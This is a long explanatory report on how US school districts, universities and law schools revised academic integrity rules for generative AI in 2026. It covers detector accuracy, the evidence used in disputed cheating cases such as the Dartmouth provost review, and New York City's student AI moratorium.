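# How schools, colleges and law schools rewrote academic integrity rules for AI in 2026

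## What academic integrity rules do and how AI unsettled them

An academic integrity rule sets out what help a student may use in assessed work, how a school proves a breach, and what penalty follows. Schools and universities had such rules long before computers, mostly to deal with copying, smuggled notes and essays that someone else had written. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content from a user's instructions, reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. US school districts, colleges and law schools spent the next few years adjusting their rules, and in 2026 several rewrote them outright.

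### The parts of a rule

An academic integrity rule has to settle what help a student may use, how strong the evidence of a breach must be, who decides, and what the penalty is. Columbia Law School's AI policy, which took effect on 1 August 2026, covers most of these. Students may use AI to study or to test an argument but may not hand in AI-generated text, and an instructor can set different terms in the course syllabus. An associate dean investigates any reported violation and decides whether there is a "reasonable basis" for believing it happened. If there is, the dean can propose an informal resolution or refer the case to another office, the Center for Student Success and Intervention. The policy lists no penalties of its own. "Reasonable basis" is only the threshold for taking a case further; to find against a student, many US colleges require that a breach be more likely than not.

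In *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, Ansari (2026) works through an ordinary assignment, a 500-word description of Albert Bandura's social learning theory, which holds that people learn largely by watching others. Suppose a student writes the description at home and hands in good work.

Before 2022 it was fairly easy to tell acceptable help from cheating, since a spelling checker corrected spelling and a friend who wrote the whole essay was plainly cheating. A chatbot does both jobs and everything in between, sometimes in reply to the same request, so a student who tries to follow a rule that allows proofreading can end up breaking it. Chris Hoofnagle, the professor who drafted the AI policy at the law school of the University of California, Berkeley, described students who asked a program to correct their grammar and got back a substantially different paper, in some cases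 with the quotations altered, according to The Law Reporters' *Berkeley School of Law Tightens AI Curbs* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported a similar case, in which a student who was still learning English wrote an assignment in his own language and translated it with DeepL, which also changed his wording. An AI detector (software that estimates whether AI wrote a text) flagged the result.

Proving a violation is even harder. When a student copies from a book or a website, the instructor can compare the essay with the source. A chatbot's 500 words on Bandura are new text, so there is no original to find. Essays from paid ghostwriters had no original either, as Ansari points out, but they cost money and took some arranging. Detectors only estimate whether AI wrote a text, and most university policies that address them advise against relying on that estimate.

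The instructor usually makes the first decision, which is whether to report the essay. Fortune found that faculty at one university had become more hesitant to raise suspected violations because they did not want to accuse students unfairly, while students worried that they would have no way to prove their innocence. Where instructors set their own AI rules, one may allow what a colleague forbids. In an NPR/Ipsos poll cited in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, more than half of schoolteachers said that their school had given them no guidance on AI.

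The penalty should match the offence. Setting one for the Bandura essay requires knowing whether the student took an outline, a paragraph or all 500 words from the chatbot, and the finished text does not reveal this. In a 2026 UK survey that Ansari cites, 94% of students used AI for assessed work, a figure that covers both permitted and forbidden uses. If forbidden use is also common, only the few who get caught are punished, and anyone reading the other students' marks will wrongly assume that those students kept the rule. Compulsory disclosure may not help much. In a small survey of 94 law students in Brazil, 71% said they did not indicate in their work when they had used AI.

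### What current models can do with coursework

Ansari chose the Bandura task because AI does it so easily, but harder assignments offer little more protection. Lepp and Kaimre (2026), in *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, gave five AI systems the real tests and exam questions from a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu. They asked the questions in Estonian, without special prompting, and graded the answers by the same criteria as students' work. All five systems scored above the average student and often got full marks on the longer programming tasks. They lost marks on a few advanced topics, on questions that required reading an image, and for some code that would not compile, which earns zero in the course's tests. The five included ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both of which newer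 models had overtaken by the end of 2026, so the best models available by then would score at least as well.

AI also does well on law exams. In spring 2026, Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and colleagues at the University of Maryland had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 take eight of their final exams and graded it on the same curve as their students. Its grades ranged from B+ to A+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). An older model, o3, had earned between B and A+ a year earlier. The professors suggested that progress might be levelling off, but acknowledged that the sample was small. A scale that stops at A+ would also hide some further improvement. Whether progress is slowing hardly matters for an integrity rule, because most of these answers would already have earned a student an A of some kind.

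Longer assignments are just as vulnerable to AI use. In a July 2026 strategy memo, the University of Chicago Law School acknowledged that AI can produce plausible, substantial academic papers without the human input that writing one is meant to involve. AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, can complete entire online courses, according to an Inside Higher Ed report quoted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026).

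The same ability makes AI a good tutor, which complicates any ban. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes an experiment in which professors wrote and answered 40 contract law questions of the kind students bring to office hours. They then judged a mixture of answers without knowing which came from colleagues and which from AI. The AI systems did about as well as the best instructor in the study. Professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12% of their peers' answers.

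Students may have been using AI to get higher grades, but this is less certain than it looks. Igor Chirikov, a researcher at Berkeley, analysed more than 500,000 grades at a large public university in Texas. The Decoder reported that in courses heavy on writing and coding assignments, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, to about 30% above its 2022 level. According to Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026), the rise was steepest where students did written tasks at home, which suggests that students used AI for some of the work.

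Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give some reason for caution in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, which uses records for 138,386 students from 2016 to 2025. If AI were doing the work, we would expect weaker students to catch up, and test scores from before college to predict grades less well in courses that rely on take-home assignments. In exploratory analyses, they did not detect any weakening in that link between test scores and grades. They also found that instructors had been moving away from vulnerable kinds of assessment since before ChatGPT. If Texas instructors were also doing this, some of the courses that Chirikov classified by their autumn 2022 syllabuses had changed by 2025.

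A third piece of evidence is a study, cited by Ansari, of 1,066 undergraduates in a course where a supervised exam replaced a take-home exam that allowed AI. The failure rate was between 2% and 6% from 2021 to 2024 and rose to 18.4% in 2025. But failures were already rare in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the take-home format itself, rather than AI, may explain much of the gap.

### The blocks of 2022 and 2023

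School districts reacted before any of this evidence existed. Los Angeles Unified, the country's second-largest district, blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices in December 2022 to "protect academic honesty" while it assessed the risks and benefits, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. New York City, the largest district, followed in January 2023. Its spokesperson instead cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the content, and said that quick answers do not build critical thinking, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. Schools could request access to study the technology, and students could still reach the site on their own phones and home computers.

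Both districts softened their positions within the year. In May 2023 New York's chancellor, David Banks, announced that the city would embrace the technology's potential, and he blamed the earlier decision on "knee-jerk fear", as Education Week (2023) reported. That August the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said that his district was working on a more open policy. According to PYMNTS's *Educators Rethink ChatGPT’s Place in the Classroom*, he argued that the block was unfair because it restricted only children who depended on the district's equipment, while those with their own devices and unfiltered internet at home were already benefiting from ChatGPT.

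### The reported shift of 2026

On 4 September 2026 the trade publication The EDU Ledger, formerly *Diverse: Issues In Higher Education*, reported that educators from primary schools to law programs were rewriting integrity rules. It claimed they were putting less effort into catching AI use and more into making sure students still learn to think. The article, *School Districts and Universities Ban AI* (2026), takes its examples from New York City, Los Angeles, Florida and the law schools at Columbia and Berkeley, and draws on a study of 50 top universities and research into AI detectors. Its headline overstates the examples, since Columbia, for example, expressly rejected a blanket ban.

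Ansari's collection of 55 policy documents, most of them from universities, gives the claim some support. Only 4 prohibit AI by default, and only 2 centre on detection and punishment. Of the 23 that take a position on detectors, 16 reject them and one requires them. But 26 of the documents come from the United Kingdom and only 4 from the United States, and they record what institutions have declared, which may differ from what their staff do. The idea behind the shift is that the important question is now what an essay can show about the student, rather than who wrote it. A school psychology researcher writing in Fortune (2026) made the same point about schools, arguing that the question is whether there is evidence that learning happened.

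Two facts complicate this account. Concern for students' thinking is not new, since New York gave it as a reason for its block in January 2023. Berkeley reopened its policy in autumn 2025 after an increase in misconduct cases linked to alleged AI misuse, partly because the old limits had proved hard to enforce. The new policy forbids more than the old one did.

The law schools acted before the districts, although The EDU Ledger's September summary opens with the districts. Berkeley announced its policy on 21 May 2026, according to California Courts Newsroom's *UC Berkeley Law School bans most AI use following plagiarism issues* (2026). Chicago adopted its strategy on 9 July, which The EDU Ledger covered separately that summer but left out of the September article. Columbia's policy took effect on 1 August. New York City and Los Angeles did not act until 2 September, according to Mills Rodrigo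 (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. New York barred AI tools that students use themselves up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles temporarily banned generative AI on district devices for the 2026–27 school year.

So the districts did not cause the law schools' rules, and there is no sign that the law schools influenced the districts. Mills Rodrigo describes pressure on the districts from parents, teachers and students, while the law schools were responding to their own faculty reviews and, at Berkeley, to misconduct cases.

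### Four kinds of response

In 2023 Brookings sorted school districts into those banning generative AI, those integrating it and those still reviewing it. These categories fit the rules of 2026 poorly, because a single institution may now forbid AI in an exam, permit it in research and teach it in a seminar. It is more useful to classify each rule by what it applies to.

**Limits on access** remove or block AI on the devices and networks a district controls, as New York City and Los Angeles have done. These limits don't have to define cheating, so they leave open whether a student who uses a chatbot at home to ask about Bandura has broken any rule.

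**Lists of permitted uses** regulate what students do. Columbia's list is fairly long, while Berkeley's default rule allows little beyond using AI to find sources. This approach is popular among universities, and 31 of Ansari's 55 documents define named categories of use. Clear categories help students who want to comply, but someone must still prove what a student did.

**Supervised assessment** controls the conditions in which students work. They write in an exam room or answer questions face to face, so the instructor doesn't have to reconstruct afterwards how they produced an answer. Chicago uses it for first-year exams. An alternative is to keep homework but make it harder to do with AI, for example by requiring local data or a personal reflection. Ansari calls this "friction" and expects it to weaken as models improve, although other researchers think well-chosen contextual tasks are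 more resilient. Supervision should stay effective for longer, but oral exams take a lot of staff time and can disadvantage students who are not native speakers or who need accommodations. Supervised exams also can't reproduce the experience of working on a paper for several weeks.

**Degree requirements for unaided work** make students show before graduating that they can do a given kind of work without AI, whatever individual instructors allow elsewhere. Boston University has taken this approach to writing. Schools still have to check that the work was unaided, so they tend to borrow methods from supervised assessment. Chicago's law school has added a related check to its degree. Students still write their substantial research paper independently, but they must then discuss it in person with the supervising professor.

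## Why proving AI use is difficult

A rule that allows some uses of AI and forbids others works only if someone can find out what a student did unsupervised. A detector's score can't show how a student used a chatbot, though the best detectors have improved a great deal since 2023 and New York City has promised "detection mechanisms" alongside its new limits on access. In several disputes that reached a critical point in 2026, other evidence mattered more than detector scores.

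### How a detector turns a text into a score

AI detectors measure style, and Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, sort them into three families. The oldest, token-statistic detectors, run an essay through a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. The model calculates how probable each word is given the words before it, and the detector averages the results. Chatbots tend to pick likely words, so a predictable essay gets a higher AI score. Zero-shot detectors also use these probabilities but process them further, for example by comparing how two models rate the same text. Developers train the third family, classifiers, on large collections of human and AI writing, and these detectors pick up whatever features separate the two.

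All three methods can misclassify plain human writing as AI-generated. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable.

A detector's score is also hard to interpret. In *Who Wrote This?*, Santiago Schnell (2026) asks what an instructor should make of a result of 98% AI-generated. It could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that resembles AI writing. A detector had flagged one of the newspaper columns by Schnell, then the provost of Dartmouth College, in August 2026.

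GPTZero, a widely used commercial detector, estimates how likely a text is to be "AI written", "human" or "mixed", then reports the most likely label with a confidence level. "AI written" includes human writing that AI has rewritten. The Berkeley students who asked for grammar corrections and got back a different paper could therefore receive the same label as a student who had AI write the whole paper.

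Anyone who uses an AI detector must choose the score at which it flags an essay. Lowering this threshold catches more AI-written essays but also wrongly flags more honest students' work. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured this trade-off using 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy. Each application included at least five essays, mostly of 250 to 500 words. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so the researchers assumed that people had written all the essays from 2020 to 2022 and counted any flag on them as a false positive.

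| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged, 2020–22 (false positives) | Applicants with at least one flag, 2020–22 | Essays flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI written", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% | 29.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI written" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% | 53.7% |
| Pangram (a rival detector): "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% | 23.2% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% | 34.5% |

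Loosening GPTZero's threshold nearly doubled the share of 2025 essays it flagged. If its error rate has stayed about the same since 2022, false positives explain only one or two percentage points of that increase. The rest is presumably real AI use, much of it partial, which this programme also forbade. A school that picks the stricter threshold to protect honest students will therefore miss much of what its rule prohibits.

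### How accurate detectors are now

Both commercial detectors did very well on the strict settings. The researchers also found no sign that international applicants, or those who had taken an English-language test, received more false positives than others. Kumar (2026), in *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It*, cites similar evidence from an independent 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research assessment, which found essentially no false positives for Pangram on medium and long passages. Pangram itself reports a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000.

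The admissions data has limits. The applicants were competing for places on a graduate programme, and their essays may not resemble a 15-year-old's homework. The researchers had no independent record of who had used AI, so they couldn't measure how much AI writing the detectors missed. GPTZero also gave them free access to its software. When the researchers removed headers and essay prompts from the files, 1,015 essays (2.7%) changed label, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. An instructor who pastes in a whole document, including the assignment wording, may get a less reliable result.

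Experienced readers are not an obvious substitute for AI detectors. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Given one essay of each kind, an officer with the group's overall accuracy would rate the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. One of the five gave nearly every essay the same rating. Because the study judged the officers against GPTZero's labels, it measured their agreement with a detector, which is not quite the same as correctly identifying AI writing.

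Publicly available research detectors vary far more than commercial ones. Park and colleagues ran 13 of them, without adjusting their settings, on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, both before and after correction by a professional editor. On the unedited versions from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The four token-statistic detectors flagged nearly all of them. RoBERTa, a classifier, flagged 93.1%, and Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector, flagged 25.2%, while four other zero-shot detectors each flagged less than 1%.

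A low false positive rate in this test doesn't make a detector good, because a program that labelled every text human would score 0%. Human corrections raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of MAGE, another classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. So a student who gets legitimate help with English may become more or less likely to face an accusation, depending on which program the instructor uses. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

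The best-known evidence of bias against second-language writers dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, as Schnell recounts. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools, responded that its detector showed a significant difference for second-language writers only on texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That paper raises the concern that detectors may also misclassify autistic writers' work, though the evidence so far is anecdotal.

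The 2023 result is a poor guide to how well current commercial detectors work, but it is still a good reason to distrust an unknown tool, or any tool used on a short answer. Altering AI-generated text can also make it less likely to be detected, as the researcher Igor Chirikov acknowledged in an interview with Maya L. Kapoor, both of UC Berkeley.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 1,000 students each hand in an essay and that AI wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays will flag 90 of these. If it has a false positive rate of 1%, it will also flag 9 of the 900 honest essays, so 9 of its 99 flags, or about one in eleven, are wrong. At a false positive rate of 4%, it will flag 36 honest essays, and 36 of its 126 flags (29%) are wrong. An instructor who takes "1% false positives" to mean a 99% chance that a flagged student cheated is mistaken, because the chance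 in this example is about 91%.

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common AI-written essays are. If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000, the same detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag 9 of those and about 10 honest essays, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1%, roughly what the strict settings achieved on the admissions essays, would make only about one flag in 101 wrong in the original example.

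Victor Kumar, who teaches philosophy, bases his case for detectors on this last kind of calculation. He supposes that AI wrote 5% of essays. At Pangram's claimed error rate, about one flag in 500 would be wrong. If the true error rate were ten times higher, about one in 50 would be. Kumar wants universities to license Pangram and switch it on by default, mainly as a deterrent. He also endorses a suggestion that a student whose essay is flagged should redo the assignment. An innocent student would then lose some time but not a grade, and only repeated flags would lead to discipline.

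Errors accumulate over a degree, however. A student who submits 40 honest papers to a detector with a 1% false positive rate has about a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99^40). At a 0.1% rate, the chance is about 4%. Both figures assume that errors are independent. If a detector reacts to a consistent feature of a person's style, fewer students will get false flags, but those who do may get several. Kumar's scheme would treat these as a pattern of cheating.

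The admissions data allow a rough check of whether false flags are independent. GPTZero's loosest setting falsely flagged 1.4% of the 2020 essays. Each applicant wrote five, so if the errors were independent, about 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one essay falsely flagged. The actual figure was 6.4%, close to the rate expected under independence. But five essays for one application are a weak guide to how errors would fall across four years of coursework.

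### How many students cheat with AI

Nobody knows whether one essay in ten is a realistic share. The figure people cite most is 9%, from a study by Chirikov and colleagues that *Science* published in May 2026. The study used a spring 2024 survey of more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 research-intensive public universities. About two-thirds of respondents said they used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users reported using it to cheat, according to Kapoor. That is roughly 6% of all students, although Kumar calls the 9% figure the rate of AI cheating. Both figures count students rather than essays, and a student who cheated once may have done everything else honestly.

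The researchers questioned students indirectly to make it easier for them to answer honestly about a sensitive subject. Chirikov still calls the number conservative, because students had to recognise that their use broke a rule, and rules differ between courses. Among daily AI users, 26% cheated, compared with 7% of monthly users. He cautions that heavy use may not cause cheating, because students already inclined to cheat may use AI more.

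The data are also old for this subject, and Chirikov himself said the survey already felt like something "from a past life". Critics in Times Higher Education (2026) pointed out that chatbots began to handle images and audio in May 2024, and that new reasoning models that September made many supposedly AI-proof tasks vulnerable. If daily use has grown since then, cheating probably has too.

Newer surveys mostly suggest an increase, although they ask different questions. The share of students who put AI-generated text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026, according to figures from the Higher Education Policy Institute, a UK think tank, reported by The Decoder. Some of that use may have been allowed. In one of Kumar's introductory courses, 68% of students admitted in an anonymous survey that they had used AI against a course's rules. The survey covered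 only one class, and the question included everything from one paragraph to whole essays. At the low end, a preprint from Edinburgh Napier University found that 5.2% of habitual users admitted to using AI "most of the time" or "always" when they knew it was forbidden, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*.

An instructor can't confidently estimate what share of a detector's flags are wrong. This uncertainty matters less for a detector with a very low false positive rate, which is the best argument for using only the strictest settings.

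### Evidence besides a detector

An AI detector returns only a label and a number. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out that nobody can check these the way they can check a plagiarism match. An investigator trying to prove a case, or a student trying to answer one, therefore needs some other record of how the work was written.

Draft history is the most natural place to look for evidence. Many word processors save earlier versions of a document and show when each passage appeared. A paper that grew over several evenings, with false starts and rearranged paragraphs, supports a student's claim to have written it. A page that appeared all at once looks suspicious, but the student may have pasted it from another of their own files. The history also doesn't show where the ideas came from.

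Chat logs can be more revealing if someone checks the dates. Kumar describes a student who sent him a ChatGPT conversation to show that they had written the first draft themselves and used ChatGPT only for feedback. But the conversation began after Kumar had confronted the student, and Pangram labelled the supposed first draft as entirely AI-written. The timing is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a detector.

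Instructors can also question the student. Someone who wrote a paper can usually explain why they chose a source or what a difficult sentence means, and the University of Chicago's law school has made a discussion like this part of its research paper. But the results can be hard to interpret. Students who are nervous or speaking a second language may struggle to defend work they wrote themselves, while a student who has carefully studied a chatbot's essay may defend it well.

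Invented citations are easier to prove than AI use. Chatbots sometimes cite books, articles or court rulings that do not exist, and anyone with access to a library catalogue or legal database can check for them. A false reference is a fault regardless of how it was produced, so a panel may not need to decide whether the student used AI. Berkeley's law school has a rule on invented citations. However, checking citations catches only careless students, and it doesn't help when an essay's sources are all real.

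A sudden fall in marks under supervision doesn't prove that any particular student cheated. At Brown University, nearly every student in a course taught by a professor named Serrano earned a near-perfect mark on a take-home midterm. The average then fell from 96% to 48% on a supervised final, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*. Administrators told Serrano to report each cheating case individually, which he called "ridiculous". His frustration is understandable, because the numbers make widespread cheating likely. But some students may have done the midterm honestly and had a bad day at the final, and the averages can't identify them.

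### Disputed accusations

In January 2026, a New York court annulled Adelphi University's finding against Orion Newby, a student with autism accused of using AI to write an essay. Newby was in his first year when he submitted the history essay in November 2024, with help from a tutor in a university support programme. Turnitin's detector gave it an AI score of 100%, and his professor gave it a zero and reported him. Newby denied that AI had written it, although according to the professor's report he said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI writing at 0%. Adelphi held him responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal.

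In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) found that this decision had no rational basis. After Adelphi's finding, the professor had emailed Newby to say that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own conclusion, and had encouraged him to contest the case. The judge thought this email undermined the accusation. She also criticised Adelphi for not letting Newby bring an adviser, not considering the results from the other detectors, and letting the same official issue the finding and decide the appeal. She ordered the university to clear his record.

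New York courts ask only whether a private university acted rationally and substantially followed its own rules, so the ruling doesn't decide who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin's detector is reliable. Under that standard, a university might still be able to rely partly on a detector if it weighed the student's evidence and offered a real appeal.

A student in Dubai lost his case even though he argued that detection software was unreliable. His university had dismissed him from a master's programme in international dispute resolution law after an investigator concluded that he had used AI for parts of his thesis and copied other material without proper acknowledgement. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* that on 29 October 2026 Dubai's Court of Cassation held that doubts about detectors did not cancel the remaining evidence. A court-appointed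 expert had found false or inaccurate legal references, including rulings that did not exist. The two courts apply different law and neither binds the other, but the Dubai university, unlike Adelphi, could point to faults in the text that an outsider could verify.

Many disputes never reach a judgment on the evidence. A University of Houston-Downtown student who received an F over allegedly AI-generated assignments won an appeal, according to *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026). A University of Michigan student whom officials put on disciplinary probation sued in February 2026. She has anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders, and she argues that staff could mistake writing traits related to her disabilities for signs of AI use. The court's July ruling settled only that she could not sue anonymously, according to Reason's *U Michigan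 Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026).

### The Dartmouth review

The most detailed public account of how a university weighed such evidence concerns Schnell, Dartmouth's provost. In August 2026 the news outlet Semafor ran guest columns from major newspapers through Pangram, including Schnell's *Washington Post* piece on AI cheating. *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (Palmer, 2026) reported that Pangram flagged the piece as at least 80% AI-generated, whereas ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026) reported that the test found it entirely AI-written. The student newspaper then tested more of his work and reported a figure of 96% across nine articles from that year. His pre-ChatGPT writing tested as human.

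Schnell said he had used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" and that the column reflected his own thinking. Palmer (2026) reports in *Dartmouth Provost's "AI Dependency" Sparks Backlash* that some students and faculty called for his dismissal, and that critics saw a double standard in the college's AI rules. The college's president appointed a committee of five, including two computer scientists, to review his conduct.

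The committee did not use Pangram or any other AI tool, although Dartmouth has authorised its professors to use Pangram on student work, according to Kumar. It asked what each publisher's rules required at the time, what records showed about how Schnell had worked, and what he had disclosed. These questions were easier to answer than who wrote a text. To show that someone broke a disclosure rule, a committee needs evidence that they used AI in a way the rule covers and that their disclosure was missing or incomplete. It doesn't have to estimate what share of the words AI generated.

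Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) gives the most detail on a chemistry paper that lists Schnell as sole author. Logs from his college Claude account show that he asked the chatbot to act as a peer reviewer, correct the manuscript's files and revise a figure. The committee concluded that he had used Claude to edit the paper substantially, fix errors in computer code and generate figures, and that the journal required him to disclose this. Schnell had told the president that he was relying on author instructions from before 2025, but the committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. In October he wrote to the journal to acknowledge using ChatGPT but did not mention Claude.

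The committee found a second violation in the *Washington Post* column because he had not disclosed his AI use, as the newspaper's policy required. It also concluded that he had not been forthcoming and had fallen short of several Dartmouth standards, including the Academic Honor Principle. The committee was not holding a disciplinary hearing and recommended no punishment.

These findings cover only some of the at least 30 pieces Schnell had published since joining Dartmouth in July 2025. The committee concentrated on those where a publisher had a rule, records pointed to AI use and the disclosure was missing or incomplete. That is a sensible way to look for violations, but it can't show how common they were. Dartmouth also reported that he did not hand over logs from his personal AI accounts or meet the committee at the time it requested. Most student cases would be harder to prove, since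 a student who uses a private account leaves no log on the college's systems.

Schnell resigned on 28 October 2026, the day after the committee submitted its report. He has denied the allegations and said he did not have an adequate opportunity to respond to them, according to Palfrey (2026) in *Academic Writing and AI*.

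## New York City and Los Angeles: limits on access in school

New York City and Los Angeles both chose to keep chatbots out of the classroom in September 2026. This leaves schools with fewer cases of AI cheating to prove, at least for work students do in class. Neither city's announcement included a new definition of cheating, so the rules for homework are still vague in both cities.

### New York's traffic-light guidance

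New York began the year with a more permissive plan. On 24 March 2026 the district released preliminary guidance that sorted uses of AI into green, yellow and red. Green uses, which were recommended, included brainstorming, scheduling and drafting routine messages, according to New York City Public Schools (2026). Yellow uses called for careful judgement and adult oversight. News 12 reported that the red list banned AI for grading, counselling and monitoring behaviour, and for decisions about discipline, placement, promotion or graduation.

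Most of these rules concerned staff. Students could use AI "for research, exploration, and creative projects" with an educator's guidance, according to Remapping Debate's *But our deal with the devil will be a good one* (2026), a critical commentary from the same week. In the guidance, the district listed "homework and academic integrity" as a topic still under development and promised a full playbook in about three months, although its press release said the guidance already included policies on academic integrity.

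By spring 2025, staff at East Side Community School in Manhattan were holding several meetings a week with students they suspected of misusing AI, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s Education Dept. is releasing a long-awaited AI policy* (2026). Without a city policy, some schools wrote their own rules on acceptable use, some banned AI, and others never formally discussed it.

The March guidance didn't satisfy parents who wanted AI out of schools. More than 1,400 had called for a ban, citing data security, privacy and plagiarism, Gothamist reported. The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, replied that young people were already using AI and that the city could not "allow our fear to make us paralyzed". Opposition was also growing inside city government. In November 2025 the Panel for Educational Policy, which oversees the district, had voted down three contracts for curricula that included AI.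 A majority of the City Council later endorsed a pause, according to *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC. The city delayed its fuller guidance for months, and the version it released in September was much stricter than the March one.

### The moratorium of 2 September

Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Samuels announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI that students use themselves. It covers 2-K, the city's classes for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. That is nearly 600,000 children, or about two-thirds of enrolment, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). The campaigners had asked for a two-year moratorium.

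The city also prohibited companion chatbots, programs designed to act as a friend or partner, in every grade. Hidalgo adds that ChatGPT, Claude and similar general-purpose chatbots are also off limits in every grade, including high school.

High school students get some access. All of them must complete two 45-minute AI literacy modules during the year, which cover how AI works, data privacy, bias and appropriate uses in school. Students in career programmes such as computer science may use the AI tools their courses require, with a teacher supervising. The city has also approved five pilots, limited to 50,000 students overall and five classes per school.

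| Pilot | Subject | What students do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quill | English | Read closely and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Mathematics | Get step-by-step coaching and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week, never for homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Set by the teacher | Practise with texts or videos that the teacher has chosen | 10–20 minutes, once or twice a week |
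| Playlab | Several | Use apps built for one assignment and check AI output for bias | Two assignments per marking period |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Several | Develop an AI solution to a community problem over a semester | One period a week |

If the moratorium covers two-thirds of students, that leaves roughly 300,000 in high school, and the pilots can reach about one in six of them. Most of the others get 90 minutes of official contact with generative AI a year.

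The Mayor's Office presents the time limits as caps, but the New York City Public Schools policy page calls them "examples of expected usage" and gives slightly different figures for Brisk. Any high school may apply for any pilot, but a student may take part in only one. The ban on using Edia for homework matters most for academic integrity because it keeps the AI help where a teacher can watch it.

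The moratorium exempts assistive technology that students with disabilities use under a formal support plan, as well as the tools that students learning English need. These exceptions are hard to avoid because the law requires the district to provide much of this technology. But a translation app can still rewrite a student's sentences, as DeepL did for the student whose essay an AI detector flagged, and the policy page has no guidance on how teachers should treat the result.

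Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons and handle administrative work if the tool has passed the district's privacy and security review. They may not use it to grade, monitor behaviour, or make decisions about students, including placement, promotion and graduation. These prohibitions largely repeat the red list from March, so the September policy changed much more for students than for staff.

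### Finding the AI in school software

*NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that New York City officials said they would withdraw 38 programs already used in schools or switch off their AI features, but did not name the programs. Hidalgo identifies two of them as Amira, a reading program, and software from the publisher HMH. Parents would have needed the complete list to check whether their child's school was complying.

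There may well be more than 38 AI tools in schools. Samuels acknowledged this possibility, noting in particular that companies add AI features when they update existing products. The city also had little data on how much AI its schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Samuels wants vendors to tell the district whenever an update adds AI. That would help, though it relies on companies to report features that could make them lose a contract.

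The city plans to review every technology tool in its schools and bar any it does not consider essential to learning. Its existing review process checks only privacy and security. The district says it wants to add checks for bias and teaching effectiveness but is still building the capacity to do so.

For now, enforcement depends mostly on staff. Mamdani told reporters that he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the policy. Michael Mulgrew, president of the United Federation of Teachers, objected that this could leave educators to work out afterwards whether their software was allowed. He wanted the city to deal with the software at its source first. His objection is reasonable, because a central office can test a product once for the whole city, whereas a teacher may have no way of knowing that a reading program added a chatbot over the summer.

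### What New York counts as cheating

Education officials have said that using AI to cheat is the same as plagiarism, with consequences ranging from a parent conference to suspension. Gothamist reported this position before the moratorium, when Samuels's predecessor, Melissa Aviles-Ramos, was chancellor, and found that many teachers did not know about it or could not enforce it.

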